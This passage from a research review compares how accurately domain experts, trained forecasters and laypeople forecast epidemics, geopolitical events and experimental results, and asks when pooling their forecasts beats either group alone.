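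The experts' big lead on fatality rates may be weak evidence of how they would compare with trained forecasters. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may simply have known the early estimates of the fatality rate. A practised forecaster would probably have looked them up. Recchia and colleagues "certainly would not conclude" that experts without forecasting training would beat large groups of practised non-experts. The comparison also used only four questions, and the answers to three of them depend on the same team's later estimates of fatality rates.

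### Volunteer crowds in the UK, Germany and Poland

An online contest in 2021 compared a mixed crowd with its expert and non-expert members separately. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, invited people through Twitter and their own networks to forecast weekly cases and deaths for 13 weeks. Of the 90 participants, 21 said they worked in infectious-disease modelling or had professional experience in a related field. The other 69 were volunteers not selected for forecasting skill.

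Bosse and colleagues took the median of everyone's forecasts, then calculated separate medians for the self-declared experts and the non-experts. They scored all three with the weighted interval score, both on the original numbers and after taking logarithms. The original scale gives most weight to weeks with high numbers, and the log scale treats a miss by a given percentage about equally whatever the level. Bosse (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, his doctoral thesis, includes the results for forecasts four weeks ahead. In this table the combined crowd scores 1, and numbers above 1 are worse:

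| | Experts, original scale | Non-experts, original scale | Experts, log scale | Non-experts, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, two weeks ahead | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Deaths, two weeks ahead | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.06 |
| Cases, four weeks ahead | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Deaths, four weeks ahead | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The combined crowd beat both groups in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, deaths four weeks ahead on the original scale, only the experts beat it. This is the most favourable result for combining the groups in any of these studies. The experts usually did better than the non-experts, but often by very little, and for deaths two weeks ahead, which group did better depended on the scale. Bosse concludes that there was no strong difference between the two groups.

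The combined crowd was also much larger. In a typical week it had about 19 forecasts of cases, eight from experts and 11 from non-experts. Suppose everyone is equally accurate, and any two people's errors have a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, whichever group they belong to. An average of eight forecasts would then typically miss by 2% to 7% more than an average of 19. The experts did 3% to 8% worse than the combined crowd in five of the eight comparisons, so crowd size could explain much of the benefit without any help from diversity. (The formula is for means, and Bosse and colleagues used medians, so this is only a rough guide.)

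The eight comparisons are also far from independent, because they reuse forecasts from the same 13 weeks. When forecasting cases two weeks ahead, the combined crowd had an average score of 40,100 and the experts 42,700, but the weekly scores had standard deviations of around 70,000. Most participants forecast only once, so the membership of both groups kept changing. Four of the paper's authors took part and supplied 22% of the forecasts.

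The crowds and the European Forecast Hub's combination of models all forecast too few cases early in the contest, then far too many when cases peaked in July. The contest website may have contributed to the participants' shared errors. Those who forecast cases or deaths directly started from a default that repeated the latest figure, which Bosse and colleagues think could have influenced them.

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes a smaller study the team had run, with forecasts from October 2020 to March 2021. It had 32 participants, mostly recruited from the team's own modelling centre in London, and a median of six forecasts per question. Seventeen called themselves experts, defined as having a background in statistics, epidemiology or forecasting, so a trained forecaster who knew no epidemiology could have counted as an expert.

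This study's most useful evidence is on whether adding a weaker forecast can help. The researchers took the median of about five other teams' models, then recalculated it with their own forecasts included. For cases two weeks ahead, the human crowd scored 11% better than the original median, while the researchers' simple model, which mostly extended the current trend, scored 40% worse. Adding both improved the median's score by 10%, and up to three weeks ahead, the median with both did at least as well as the median with either one alone. Including the much weaker model therefore did no harm over that range and may have helped.

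The crowd's forecasts of deaths were 26% worse than the other teams' median, and the trend model's were 79% worse. Adding both made the median 1% worse two weeks ahead and 5% worse four weeks ahead. But another of the team's models, which predicted deaths from earlier cases, improved the median at every horizon even though it was 22% less accurate by itself.

Bosse's thesis concludes that adding forecasts was generally advantageous, even when the new model was worse than the existing combination. The results for deaths support this less well. The clearest example involves a computer model rather than a group of people, and the benefit depended on how the forecasts were combined. When the researchers used means instead of medians, adding the same model mostly did slight harm. They suggest that the model was right about which way the combined forecast should move but overshot, which distorts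 a mean more than a median. A less accurate group whose errors offset the other group's might therefore be more useful in a median than in a mean.

### Ebola responders and public health officials

Two newer studies compare experts with models rather than with human non-experts. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Ebola experts, most of them from the World Health Organization or the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, to get forecasts for the final months of the 2018–2020 epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each expert distributed 20 chips, each worth a 5% probability, across ranges for the number of cases a local health zone might report the next month. The researchers used these to calculate the probability of at least 2, 6, 10 and 20 cases, and compared the experts' forecasts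 with those from two models of how the disease spreads between zones.

Across the zones that every expert assessed, the experts' average forecast was about as accurate as the models. But 12 of the 15 experts gave too high a chance of a zone having at least two cases and too low a chance of it having at least 20. In January they gave Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22. Adding more experts who shared this bias could not have corrected it.

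Munday and colleagues also tested a mixed forecast that weighted the experts and the models equally. For the two-case threshold, it was more accurate than the experts' average, but one of the models was the most accurate forecast. Experts could also nominate zones outside the main list that they thought were at risk. In those zones, the experts' average beat the models every month, and adding the models made it worse. Even within one epidemic, then, whether combining the two helped depended on the zone.

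In *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025) asked 114 public health officials, epidemiologists and modelers at a November 2024 workshop to forecast two features of Pennsylvania's coming flu season, with five minutes per question. They compared the participants' combined forecasts with a simple model's. For the share of cases caused by the H3 type of flu, the experts assigned a 25% probability to the correct range and the model assigned 6%. For the peak number of hospitalizations, the experts assigned 5% and the model assigned 7%.

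An equal mix of the expert and model forecasts would not have beaten the experts alone. Its average log score would have been −2.34, compared with −2.19 for the experts and −2.74 for the model. The experts were far ahead on the first question and the model was slightly ahead on the second, so relative to the experts, the mix would have lost more on the first than it gained on the second.

The question about hospitalizations also shows that large crowds can share an error. Hospitalizations peaked at 4,318, more than three times the peak in any of the previous three seasons. Many experts had reasoned from those seasons, and one wrote that "Prior flu seasons have peaks around 1K in January". A generalist starting from base rates would probably have looked at the same numbers. Hoyt and colleagues acknowledge that, without non-experts for comparison, they couldn't separate the value of public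 health expertise from general forecasting ability.

### What a mixed pool could gain

The comparisons of experts with Metaculus users and with numerate laypeople provide nine pairs of medians for a quantity, counting US deaths by the end of 2020. The medians bracketed the truth in only two of the nine, and their plain average never beat the closer one. If two groups' errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of bracketing is

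arccos(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the error correlation. Independent errors would bracket the truth half the time. Two in nine corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, though nine questions, several of them closely related, can give only a rough idea. At that correlation, a plain average beats the better group only if the worse group's typical error is less than about 13% larger.

Metaculus users and the experts were much further apart than that on the questions about April and May, as were the experts and laypeople on most of the British questions. In the UK contest, though, expert and non-expert scores were within about 12% of each other in six of the eight comparisons, and the combined crowd won all six. It won one of the other two, where the gap was just over 20%. This fits the theory reasonably well, with the caveat about crowd size.

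If trained forecasters replaced the laypeople, the gap in accuracy would probably shrink, since trained forecasters are better calibrated and would look up basic facts such as published fatality rates. But the error correlation might rise, because the forecasters would rely on the same reports and past outbreaks as the experts. In the 2020 vaccine panel, experts and forecasters with strong records were both too pessimistic. If the two groups were equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would cut squared error by about 12% at an error correlation of 0.77, but by only 5% at 0.9.

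None of these studies measured that correlation for trained forecasters, and none compared panels of equal size. It is even unclear which group is more accurate, since Metaculus users beat US modelers on most short-range questions, while British experts easily beat the public. An equal mix could have beaten both groups in some of these settings and done worse than the better group alone in others.

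## Geopolitical tournaments with analysts, specialists and trained forecasters

The best-known claim about trained forecasters comes from geopolitics, where superforecasters supposedly beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. The tournament behind this claim collected far more forecasts than any of the epidemic studies. But the main published comparisons did not include a mixed pool of specialists and trained forecasters alongside each group alone, so any conclusion about mixing has to be inferred from the groups' separate scores.

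### Political experts before there were superforecasters

From 1987 to 2003, Philip Tetlock collected the forecasts he reported in *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked professionals for the probabilities of events up to five years away, such as a nonviolent end to apartheid in South Africa or a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), many did worse than random guessing, and simple extrapolations of past trends beat all of them. "Hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many small ones.

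Tetlock had no trained forecasters to compare with these experts, because nobody had yet selected people for their accuracy across many subjects. Yagudin therefore thought the book's evidence didn't fit the 2022 review he wrote with Leech. Tetlock's "dilettantes", the experts forecasting outside their own area, did about as well as the specialists, while undergraduates did far worse. A general education in politics therefore seems to have mattered more than detailed knowledge of one region.

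Equally accurate groups are good candidates for pooling, but the specialists and dilettantes had similar training and may not have disagreed much.

### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA launched its tournament after a National Academy of Sciences report urged intelligence agencies to track how accurate their forecasts were. From 2011 to 2015, five university-based teams competed to give the best probabilities on subjects such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. Most questions concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable probability would lie between 10% and 90%.

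Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Mellers, Stone and colleagues describe an experiment from its first year, in which the project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probability, training in imagining different scenarios, or no training. Volunteers were also randomly assigned to work alone, alone but with access to other people's forecasts, or in teams of about 15. Probability training and teamwork both improved accuracy.

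The benefit of training lasted through all four years. When volunteers noted which of the principles they had used, comparing the event with similar past events was the only one significantly associated with better forecasts. If specialists tend to skip this step, trained forecasters could add it to a mixed pool.

Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year, and that the year-to-year correlation in accuracy across all participants was 0.65.

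The project's official forecasts drew on the whole crowd, not just the superforecasters. Its algorithms gave more weight to people with good records, then extremized the result (moved it closer to 0% or 100%). These forecasts beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the best algorithms were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all daily forecasts. However, the control group's forecast was a simple average, so these margins reflect a better formula as well as better forecasters. The 30% claim has the same problem.

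### Where the 30% came from

In November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. People usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues as evidence for this figure. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than 20% of the paper's 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so the figure probably came from earlier results.

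Goldstein and colleagues compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where people with access to a classified network used points to trade shares in future events. For a share that pays one point if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, a price of 0.6 points implies a probability of about 60%. According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), the market ran from 2010 to 2020 and received an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

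The gap between the volunteers and the analysts depended on how the researchers combined the volunteers' forecasts:

| Forecast from the volunteers | Compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| The project's best algorithm | 34.7% less error (a score of 0.15 against 0.23) |
| The volunteers' own prediction market | About 10% less error, not statistically significant |
| A plain average of the volunteers | Notably more error |
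| Superforecasters only | Not tested |

The best algorithm, All Surveys Logit, weighted volunteers' most recent forecasts by each person's past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, then extremized the weighted forecast. Goldstein and colleagues picked it after seeing the results, which would normally exaggerate its lead, but they reported that several of the project's other methods were within 2% of it. The larger problem is that nobody applied a comparable algorithm to the analysts' forecasts.

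The scoring may also have favored the volunteers' polls. Goldstein and colleagues averaged the daily Brier scores within each question and then across questions, so each day counts for more on a question that closes early. A question asking whether something will happen by a certain date closes early only if it happens, so forecasting slightly too high improves the expected score. Leech and Yagudin note that the project used this measure to reward the volunteers in its polls, while both prediction markets used a different rule.

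Comparing the two markets avoids these problems. Both markets also used the same type of trading system, which matters because the system affects accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared two types in an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Markets with an automated scoring rule, like those in Goldstein and colleagues' comparison, were more accurate than markets in which traders bought from and sold to each other.

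Leech and Yagudin report in their article for IFP that when both sides used similar systems, the volunteers' lead was about 10% and not statistically significant. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying that the project beat the analysts' market by 25% or 30%, which was about the margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own market. If so, the ordinary volunteers' market and the analysts' market were about equally accurate.

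This is still a remarkable result for people without security clearances. It just isn't evidence that superforecasters beat analysts by 30%.

### Good Judgment's reply

Leech and Yagudin's review at first also described Goldstein and colleagues' result as a win for superforecasters. They changed the wording after a commenter objected that All Surveys Logit used thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment then confirmed that the comparison included no superforecaster-only pool. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that imprecise language on the company's website added to the confusion.

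They also offer an indirect argument for the superforecasters. In the tournament's fourth year, the superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% the year before, so a superforecaster market might have beaten it by a similar margin, with both groups using markets.

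That is a reasonable guess, but the two comparisons used different questions in different years, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that two methods are equally good. The project had also selected its superforecasters from thousands of people based on their track records. An equivalent group of analysts would be the most accurate 2% of the market's users, or about 86 people.

The inflated version of the claim still appears on Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The site summarizes Good Judgment's account of its track record as showing that superforecasters outperform CIA analysts who have classified information by roughly 30%.

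It is also unclear whether the analysts were acting as domain experts. In a comment on the 2022 review, Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, points out that intelligence analysts tend to specialize, but the market covered a wide range of topics and analysts could choose what to forecast. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have kept to African politics, or might have bet on the ruble for fun. On many questions, the analysts' market may already have been a kind of mixed pool, with a few specialists and a larger number of well-informed generalists but no trained forecasters.

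### Specialists' reports against the analysts' market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, tested analysts on their assigned subjects. They took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted them as questions on the analysts' market. Each report gave the consensus of analysts from several agencies who were among the most expert on its topic.

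The reports gave their forecasts in words, such as "moderate confidence", so Stastny and Lehner asked five other experienced analysts to read them and infer a probability for each question. Such phrases are easy to misread. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes an official who used "chance" to mean "not too good", while President Kennedy allegedly took it to mean something more likely. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one of these analysts read, the inferred probabilities differed by at least 50 percentage points.

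The inferred forecasts missed by an average of 41.6 percentage points, compared with 30.2 for the market. The market had newer information, since at least 13 days passed between a report's publication and the posting of its questions. But this seems to explain little of the gap, because the average miss fell only to 39.4 points when the readers adjusted their inferred forecasts for recent events.

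Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argues that the study largely measured the forecasting skill of its five readers. The readers gave their own forecasts before opening each report, and those whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports. The correlation between the two average scores was 0.98, but across only five people.

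The readers' initial forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, about the same as the market's 0.188. The forecasts they inferred from the reports scored worse, at 0.252. Part of the specialists' apparent disadvantage may therefore come from turning their words into numbers.

After reading the reports, the readers also updated their own forecasts. Mandel gives these an average score of 0.150, marginally better than the market, but the number is doubtful, which weakens it as evidence for combining specialist knowledge with another analyst's judgment. The reported standard deviation is 0.355, and scores between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have one above about 0.357. To come that close to the limit, nearly all the scores would have to be almost exactly 0 or 1, which would mean that the readers were virtually certain about nearly every question. The score for the precisely worded questions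 has the same problem. Stastny and Lehner, working from the same data, found that the updated forecasts were more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, which was not a significant improvement.

In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the forecast in the report after reading it, and 32 of these changes improved accuracy. Stastny and Lehner take this as a sign that readers learned something from the specialists' analysis even when they rejected the conclusion. The improvement could also have occurred because most of the events didn't happen, so readers who lowered their forecasts would usually have become more accurate regardless of what they had learned.

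Only 18 of the 99 events happened. Judging by the number of forecasts in each probability range, the reports gave the events an average chance of about 43%, and the market about 35%. Giving every event an 18% chance would have scored about 0.15, much better than the reports and at least roughly as well as the market, though nobody knew that rate in advance. Because the specialists and the market both overestimated the events' chances, averaging their forecasts would have kept much of the error. A group trained to ask how often such events occur might have helped more, but the study didn't include one.

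### Self-rated expertise

The Good Judgment Project asked its volunteers to rate their expertise on each question from 1 to 5, but didn't separate them into specialists and generalists. In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) used these ratings to combine forecasts from 2,365 volunteers on 166 events. High ratings were rare, with 8.2% at 4 and 2.1% at 5.

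In their model, a person in expertise group j gives a forecast with log-odds

y = bⱼx + noise,

where x is the log-odds that the crowd's combined information would justify. A group with b below 1 is too cautious. If the information justifies 80% and b is 0.5, for example, the group's forecasts will center on 67%.

All five groups were too cautious, but people who rated themselves as more expert were generally less so. Under the model, the probability that each level improved on the one below it was 87%. The main uncertainty was about the difference between the two lowest levels, which suggests that people are poor at judging how little they know about an unfamiliar subject.

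This gave the self-described experts more influence. The model assumes that forecasts on the same question are equally noisy at every level of expertise, so a person's weight is proportional to b. Someone in a group with a b of 0.8 would get a third more weight than someone in a group with a b of 0.6. If the self-described experts' forecasts were noisier, they should get less weight than the model gives them.

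The gain in accuracy from using the ratings is unclear. The full model averaged a daily Brier score of 0.096, against 0.100 for a simpler version that ignored expertise. But the simpler version also left out a step that corrected the crowd's overall caution, which could account for the whole difference. A moving average that could weight the five groups differently, but did not extremize, scored 0.111, the worst of the seven methods.

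Self-rated expertise also seems to be a poor way to identify accurate forecasters. In an October 2022 comment on the review, Yagudin quoted a newer study's conclusion that asking forecasters about their expertise "is not useful" for predicting who will be consistently accurate. Tested knowledge is more informative, as Mellers, Stone and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a political knowledge test made better forecasts.

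They give an example of how such knowledge could help. In 2011, the project asked whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September. Someone who read that most members favored recognition might have thought it was imminent, unless they knew the institution well enough to realize how easily powerful members can delay a vote. A specialist who knows this could improve a mixed pool, but so could a trained forecaster who looks it up.

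### Would a mixed pool have won?

All Surveys Logit combined superforecasters, ordinary volunteers and people who considered themselves experts. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* explains that the project's weighting methods relied more heavily on the superforecasters. The project came closest to testing such a mixture against one of its parts in the fourth year, when it compared All Surveys Logit with the superforecasters' own market and found no significant difference. But that comparison was between a poll and a market, and most of the people added to the superforecasters were ordinary volunteers rather than specialists.

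The scores from the other comparisons can still show how different two groups' errors had to be for a mixture to win. Using the formulas from earlier sections, these are the highest error correlations at which pooling would have helped:

| Better forecast | Weaker forecast | Extra squared error of the weaker one | A plain average wins below | The weaker one deserves some weight below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
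| Volunteers' market | Analysts' market | 11% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Analysts' market | Specialists' reports | 34% | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Project's best algorithm | Analysts' market | 53% | 0.59 | 0.81 |

If the correlation was 0.8 in each case, averaging the two markets would have produced 5% less squared error than the volunteers' market alone. Averaging the specialists' reports with the analysts' market would have produced 5% more squared error than that market alone, and averaging the analysts' market with the project's best algorithm would have produced 13% more than the algorithm alone. Correlations this high are common on yes/no questions.

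So a plain average of the two markets may well have beaten both, while adding the analysts' market to the project's best forecast at equal weight probably would have made it worse. Putting the analysts' individual forecasts through the same algorithm as the volunteers' would have been more promising. The analysts had secret evidence that the volunteers lacked, and extremizing a combined forecast should help most in that situation. However, Ruhl cites experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information because they assumed it was better. If analysts do this, their extra evidence may help less than they think.

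The intelligence agencies had the forecasts needed for a mixed pool but made little use of them. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, none of whom knew of any attempt to include forecasts from prediction polls in finished intelligence reports. One estimated that only 10 to 20 reports had ever cited the analysts' market. When asked how to make such projects permanent, 60% of the interviewees raised bureaucratic politics, such as analysts' lack of professional incentives to use the forecasts, and 56% raised a lack of interest in numerical probabilities.

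Later work has done little to fill the gap. *Superforecasting reality check* (2021) is about identifying superforecasters more quickly in a small pool of experts. If that can be done reliably, an organizer might not need two separate groups, but it is a different problem from combining experts with generalists. Results from CSET Foretell, a later forecasting tournament, suggest that labels for skilled forecasters can be unreliable. Leech and Yagudin report that a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than that of a team of designated "top forecasters". Combining experts with the second team would have been a poor test of what trained forecasters can add.

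### When the analysts were right about Ukraine

A crowd can underestimate a risk when it lacks the analysts' evidence, as happened before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. US intelligence called the risk of an invasion "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Leech and Yagudin recount in the IFP article that Metaculus users didn't put the probability above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv began, forecasters gave a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

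The forecasters in the crowd could read the official warnings but not the intelligence behind them, so they had to decide how far to trust the agencies. For about two months, they seem to have trusted the agencies too little.

A mixed pool would have beaten the crowd on this question but not the analysts. If "very high" meant 85% while the crowd was at 45%, the average of the two forecasts would have been 65%, with a Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.30 for the crowd and 0.02 for the analysts. Averaging would have been reasonable for someone who didn't know which source to believe, but someone who knew that the analysts had strong private evidence should have given them most of the weight.

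It is only one event, though, and people remember it because the agencies were right. Metaculus is also open to anyone, so the episode doesn't show how a selected group of superforecasters would have done. To set the weights in advance, an organizer would need to know how often "very high" warnings come true, including the forgotten ones.

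## Predicting the results of scientific studies: researchers and non-experts

Forecasts of experimental results allow cleaner comparisons between groups than forecasts of epidemics or wars. A single experiment can have more than a dozen outcomes to predict. Everyone can read the same description and answer the same questions once, so nobody gains by updating later, and researchers can score the answers within weeks. But trained forecasters have rarely taken part. The non-experts are mostly students, online workers and members of the public, though researchers have sometimes selected the most promising of them.

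### Pressing two keys for ten minutes

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope recruited 9,861 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $1 each to press "a" and "b" alternately for ten minutes. Each pair of presses earned a point. About 550 workers saw each of the 18 versions of the instructions, called treatments, which differed in a paragraph about bonuses or other motivation.

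DellaVigna and Pope showed forecasters the average score in three treatments: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. The forecasters predicted the averages for the other 15. To prevent leaks, DellaVigna and Pope did not look at those results until the academics had finished.

| Treatment | Average score | Academics' average forecast |
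|---|---|---|
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 | 2,057 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 1,657 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, to the Red Cross | 1,907 | 1,894 |
| 10 cents per 100 points, to the Red Cross | 1,918 | 1,997 |
| 40 cents whatever the score | 1,602 | 1,709 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, paid in two weeks | 2,004 | 1,933 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, paid in four weeks | 1,970 | 1,895 |
| 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,136 | 1,955 |
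| 40 cents, lost if the score is below 2,000 | 2,155 | 2,002 |
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,188 | 2,007 |
| 1% chance of $1 per 100 points | 1,896 | 1,967 |
| 50% chance of 2 cents per 100 points | 1,977 | 1,941 |
| No bonus, told that many others passed 2,000 | 1,848 | 1,877 |
| No bonus, promised a comparison with others | 1,761 | 1,850 |
| No bonus, asked to try hard | 1,740 | 1,757 |

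The academics' average forecast was typically off by about 5% of the score. Their largest error was for the bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points. They expected it to raise the score by 136 points compared with no bonus, but it raised the score by 362.

The 208 academics were behavioral economists, other economists and psychologists. DellaVigna and Pope gave the same survey to four other groups, and drew random panels of five and 20 from each to see how much averaging helped. These are the mean absolute errors, in points:

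| Group | One person | Five averaged | Twenty averaged | Whole group averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics (208) | 169 | 114 | 99 | 93 |
| Economics PhD students (147) | 168 | 113 | 98 | 92 |
| Undergraduates (158) | 188 | 116 | 94 | 88 |
| MBA students (160) | 198 | 129 | 111 | 101 |
| Online workers (762) | 272 | 170 | 150 | 147 |

Individually, the undergraduates were less accurate than the academics, but their average forecast was at least as accurate. The difference between 88 and 93 points is too small to mean much with only 15 treatments. The undergraduates were students at Chicago and Berkeley who had taken an economics course, so they were not a random sample of the public.

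The squared errors show how this can happen. For a random panel of n people, the expected squared error is roughly

12,606 + 37,216/n for academics, and

9,769 + 50,502/n for undergraduates.

The first number in each line is the squared error of the whole group's average, and the second measures how widely individual predictions vary around that average. The two groups' errors are equal at a panel size of about five, so academics would have been more accurate in panels of three and undergraduates in panels of 20. Lamberson and Page's theory predicts this kind of reversal.

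### What a mix of academics and undergraduates would have scored

DellaVigna and Pope did not score a mixed pool, but their results allow an estimate of its accuracy that depends on one unknown, the correlation between the errors of the two groups' averages. They show the undergraduates' average for each treatment only in a graph. Both groups tended to guess too low, which would raise the correlation.

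| Assumed error correlation | Estimated squared error, five of each | Estimated squared error, both whole groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13,900 | 9,500 |
| 0.8 | 14,400 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 15,000 | 10,600 |
| Undergraduates alone, same panel size or whole group | 14,800 | 9,800 |

The mix of whole groups would have beaten the academics at any correlation, but it would have beaten the undergraduates only if the correlation was below about 0.75. In panels of ten, that limit rises to about 0.87, because the academics' smaller individual scatter matters more in a small panel. Across this range of correlations, the mix would have done only slightly better or worse than the undergraduates alone, from 6% better to 8% worse.

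### Good at the order, bad at the level

The online workers' average forecast had by far the largest error, but it put the treatments in nearly the right order. Its rank correlation with the results was 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics. The workers erred mostly by guessing too low for all the treatments. A quarter of them had forecasts averaging at least 200 points below the true mean, perhaps because they had to drag each slider up from the left.

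A plain average of the academics' and online workers' forecasts would have beaten the academics only if the two groups' errors had a correlation below about 0.41, which is unlikely when both guessed too low. Another way to combine the groups is to raise all of the online workers' forecasts by the same amount, until their overall mean matches the academics'. DellaVigna and Pope's statistical model implies that the online crowd was about 139 points too low on average, which accounts for some 19,300 of its squared error of 23,660. The academics were only 41 points too low on average, so the shifted forecasts would have had a squared error of about 6,000, less than half the academics' 12,606.

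This estimate is fairly sensitive to how far off the online crowd was. If the crowd was really 130 points too low, the figure is about 8,500. The right correction is also easy to think of after seeing the results. Still, the two groups probably knew different things in this case, and a plain average would have lost that advantage.

### Credentials against a one-question test

Within the academic group, the usual signs of expertise did not predict greater accuracy. Full professors had errors about 16 points larger than assistant professors', and the least-cited third or so of the group did best. Field and experience using Mechanical Turk for research made little difference. Academics who had published on the topic of a treatment were no better at forecasting it, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 9 points. The academics had expected the 15 most-cited to do better and the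 PhD students to do worse.

Accuracy on a single question, about the 4-cent treatment, was more informative. Predicting this result requires no theory of human motivation, because the forecaster has already seen the results for 1 cent and 10 cents. Interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale gives 2,117, and the actual result was 2,132. Academics missed by an average of 88 points, undergraduates by 163 and online workers by 265. Online workers who were 100 points closer on this question were, on average, 31 points closer on each of the others. For academics, the difference was about 10 points.

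DellaVigna and Pope combined this test with measures of effort and confidence to predict who would forecast well. They fitted the prediction rule to nine tenths of each group and applied it to the remaining tenth, rotating until they had covered everyone. They then took the 20% of each group with the best predicted accuracy and scored them on the other 14 treatments:

| Forecasters | Mean absolute error, one person | Mean absolute error, twenty averaged |
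|---|---|---|
| All academics | 175 | 101 |
| Selected academics | 173 | 102 |
| Selected students | 148 | 76 |
| Selected online workers | 189 | 82 |

Averages of 20 selected non-experts clearly beat averages of 20 academics. The online workers are a better example of this than the students, because DellaVigna and Pope selected the students from a pool that included the economics PhD students. Selecting the online workers cut the error of a 20-person average from 149 points to 82.

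The better a group is, the harder it is for a mixed pool to beat it. If absolute errors are a fair guide to squared errors, adding 20 academics to 20 selected students at equal weight would have helped only if the errors of the two groups' averages correlated below about 0.47. For selected online workers, the limit is about 0.59. Giving the academics a smaller weight would still have helped at correlations up to about 0.75 with the students and 0.81 with the online workers. Selecting people on a test, as in the "select crowds" discussed earlier, looks like a more dependable improvement here than mixing the groups equally.

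These selected non-experts are only a partial stand-in for trained forecasters. DellaVigna and Pope called them "superforecasters", but they had shown their accuracy on only one question, in a survey that took most people less than half an hour. They had no training in probability or feedback on earlier forecasts, and they gave single numbers instead of probabilities. The question used to select them also came from the same experiment as the questions that followed. An actual superforecaster would presumably have got that 4-cent question about right, but it is less clear that they would also have predicted how people respond to a gift or a lottery.

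### Will the finding replicate?

A replication repeats a published study, usually with more participants, to see whether the result appears again. Each replication gives forecasters a yes/no question, and past replications provide a useful base rate. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reports that about half the findings held up in a large project covering psychology, economics, education, business, sociology and political science.

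Researchers can predict better than chance whether a study will replicate. Anna Dreber and colleagues introduced prediction markets for this purpose in 2015, letting psychologists trade contracts that paid out if a study replicated. Counting a price above 50% as a prediction that the study would replicate, the markets were right for 71% of the 41 studies with results, and a survey of the same people was right for 58%. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments, of which 13 (62%) replicated. Their market's prices had implied an average chance of 63%. When Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled 103 findings from four such projects in 2021, markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 71%.

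Those projects recruited researchers, and DellaVigna and Pope point out that the early ones did not systematically compare experts with non-experts. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* provides part of that comparison. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues asked 233 people without a psychology doctorate whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time when given only a description of each study, and 67% when also told how strong the original evidence was.

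That is close to the researchers' 71% to 73%, though the sets of studies differ. Much of the researchers' advantage may come from reading the statistics, such as noticing that a surprising claim rests on a small sample and a borderline result. A trained forecaster could learn to do that in an afternoon. If so, the two groups would be almost equally accurate, which favors pooling their forecasts, but they would also rely on the same clues, which reduces the benefit of pooling.

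In the repliCATS project, based at the University of Melbourne, members of small groups made private estimates, held a discussion and then privately revised their estimates. Experienced participants and beginners both judged 100 claims from early COVID-19 research, 29 of which were then tested in new replications. After discussion, the experienced participants classified 61% correctly and the beginners 69%, a difference well within the range of chance.

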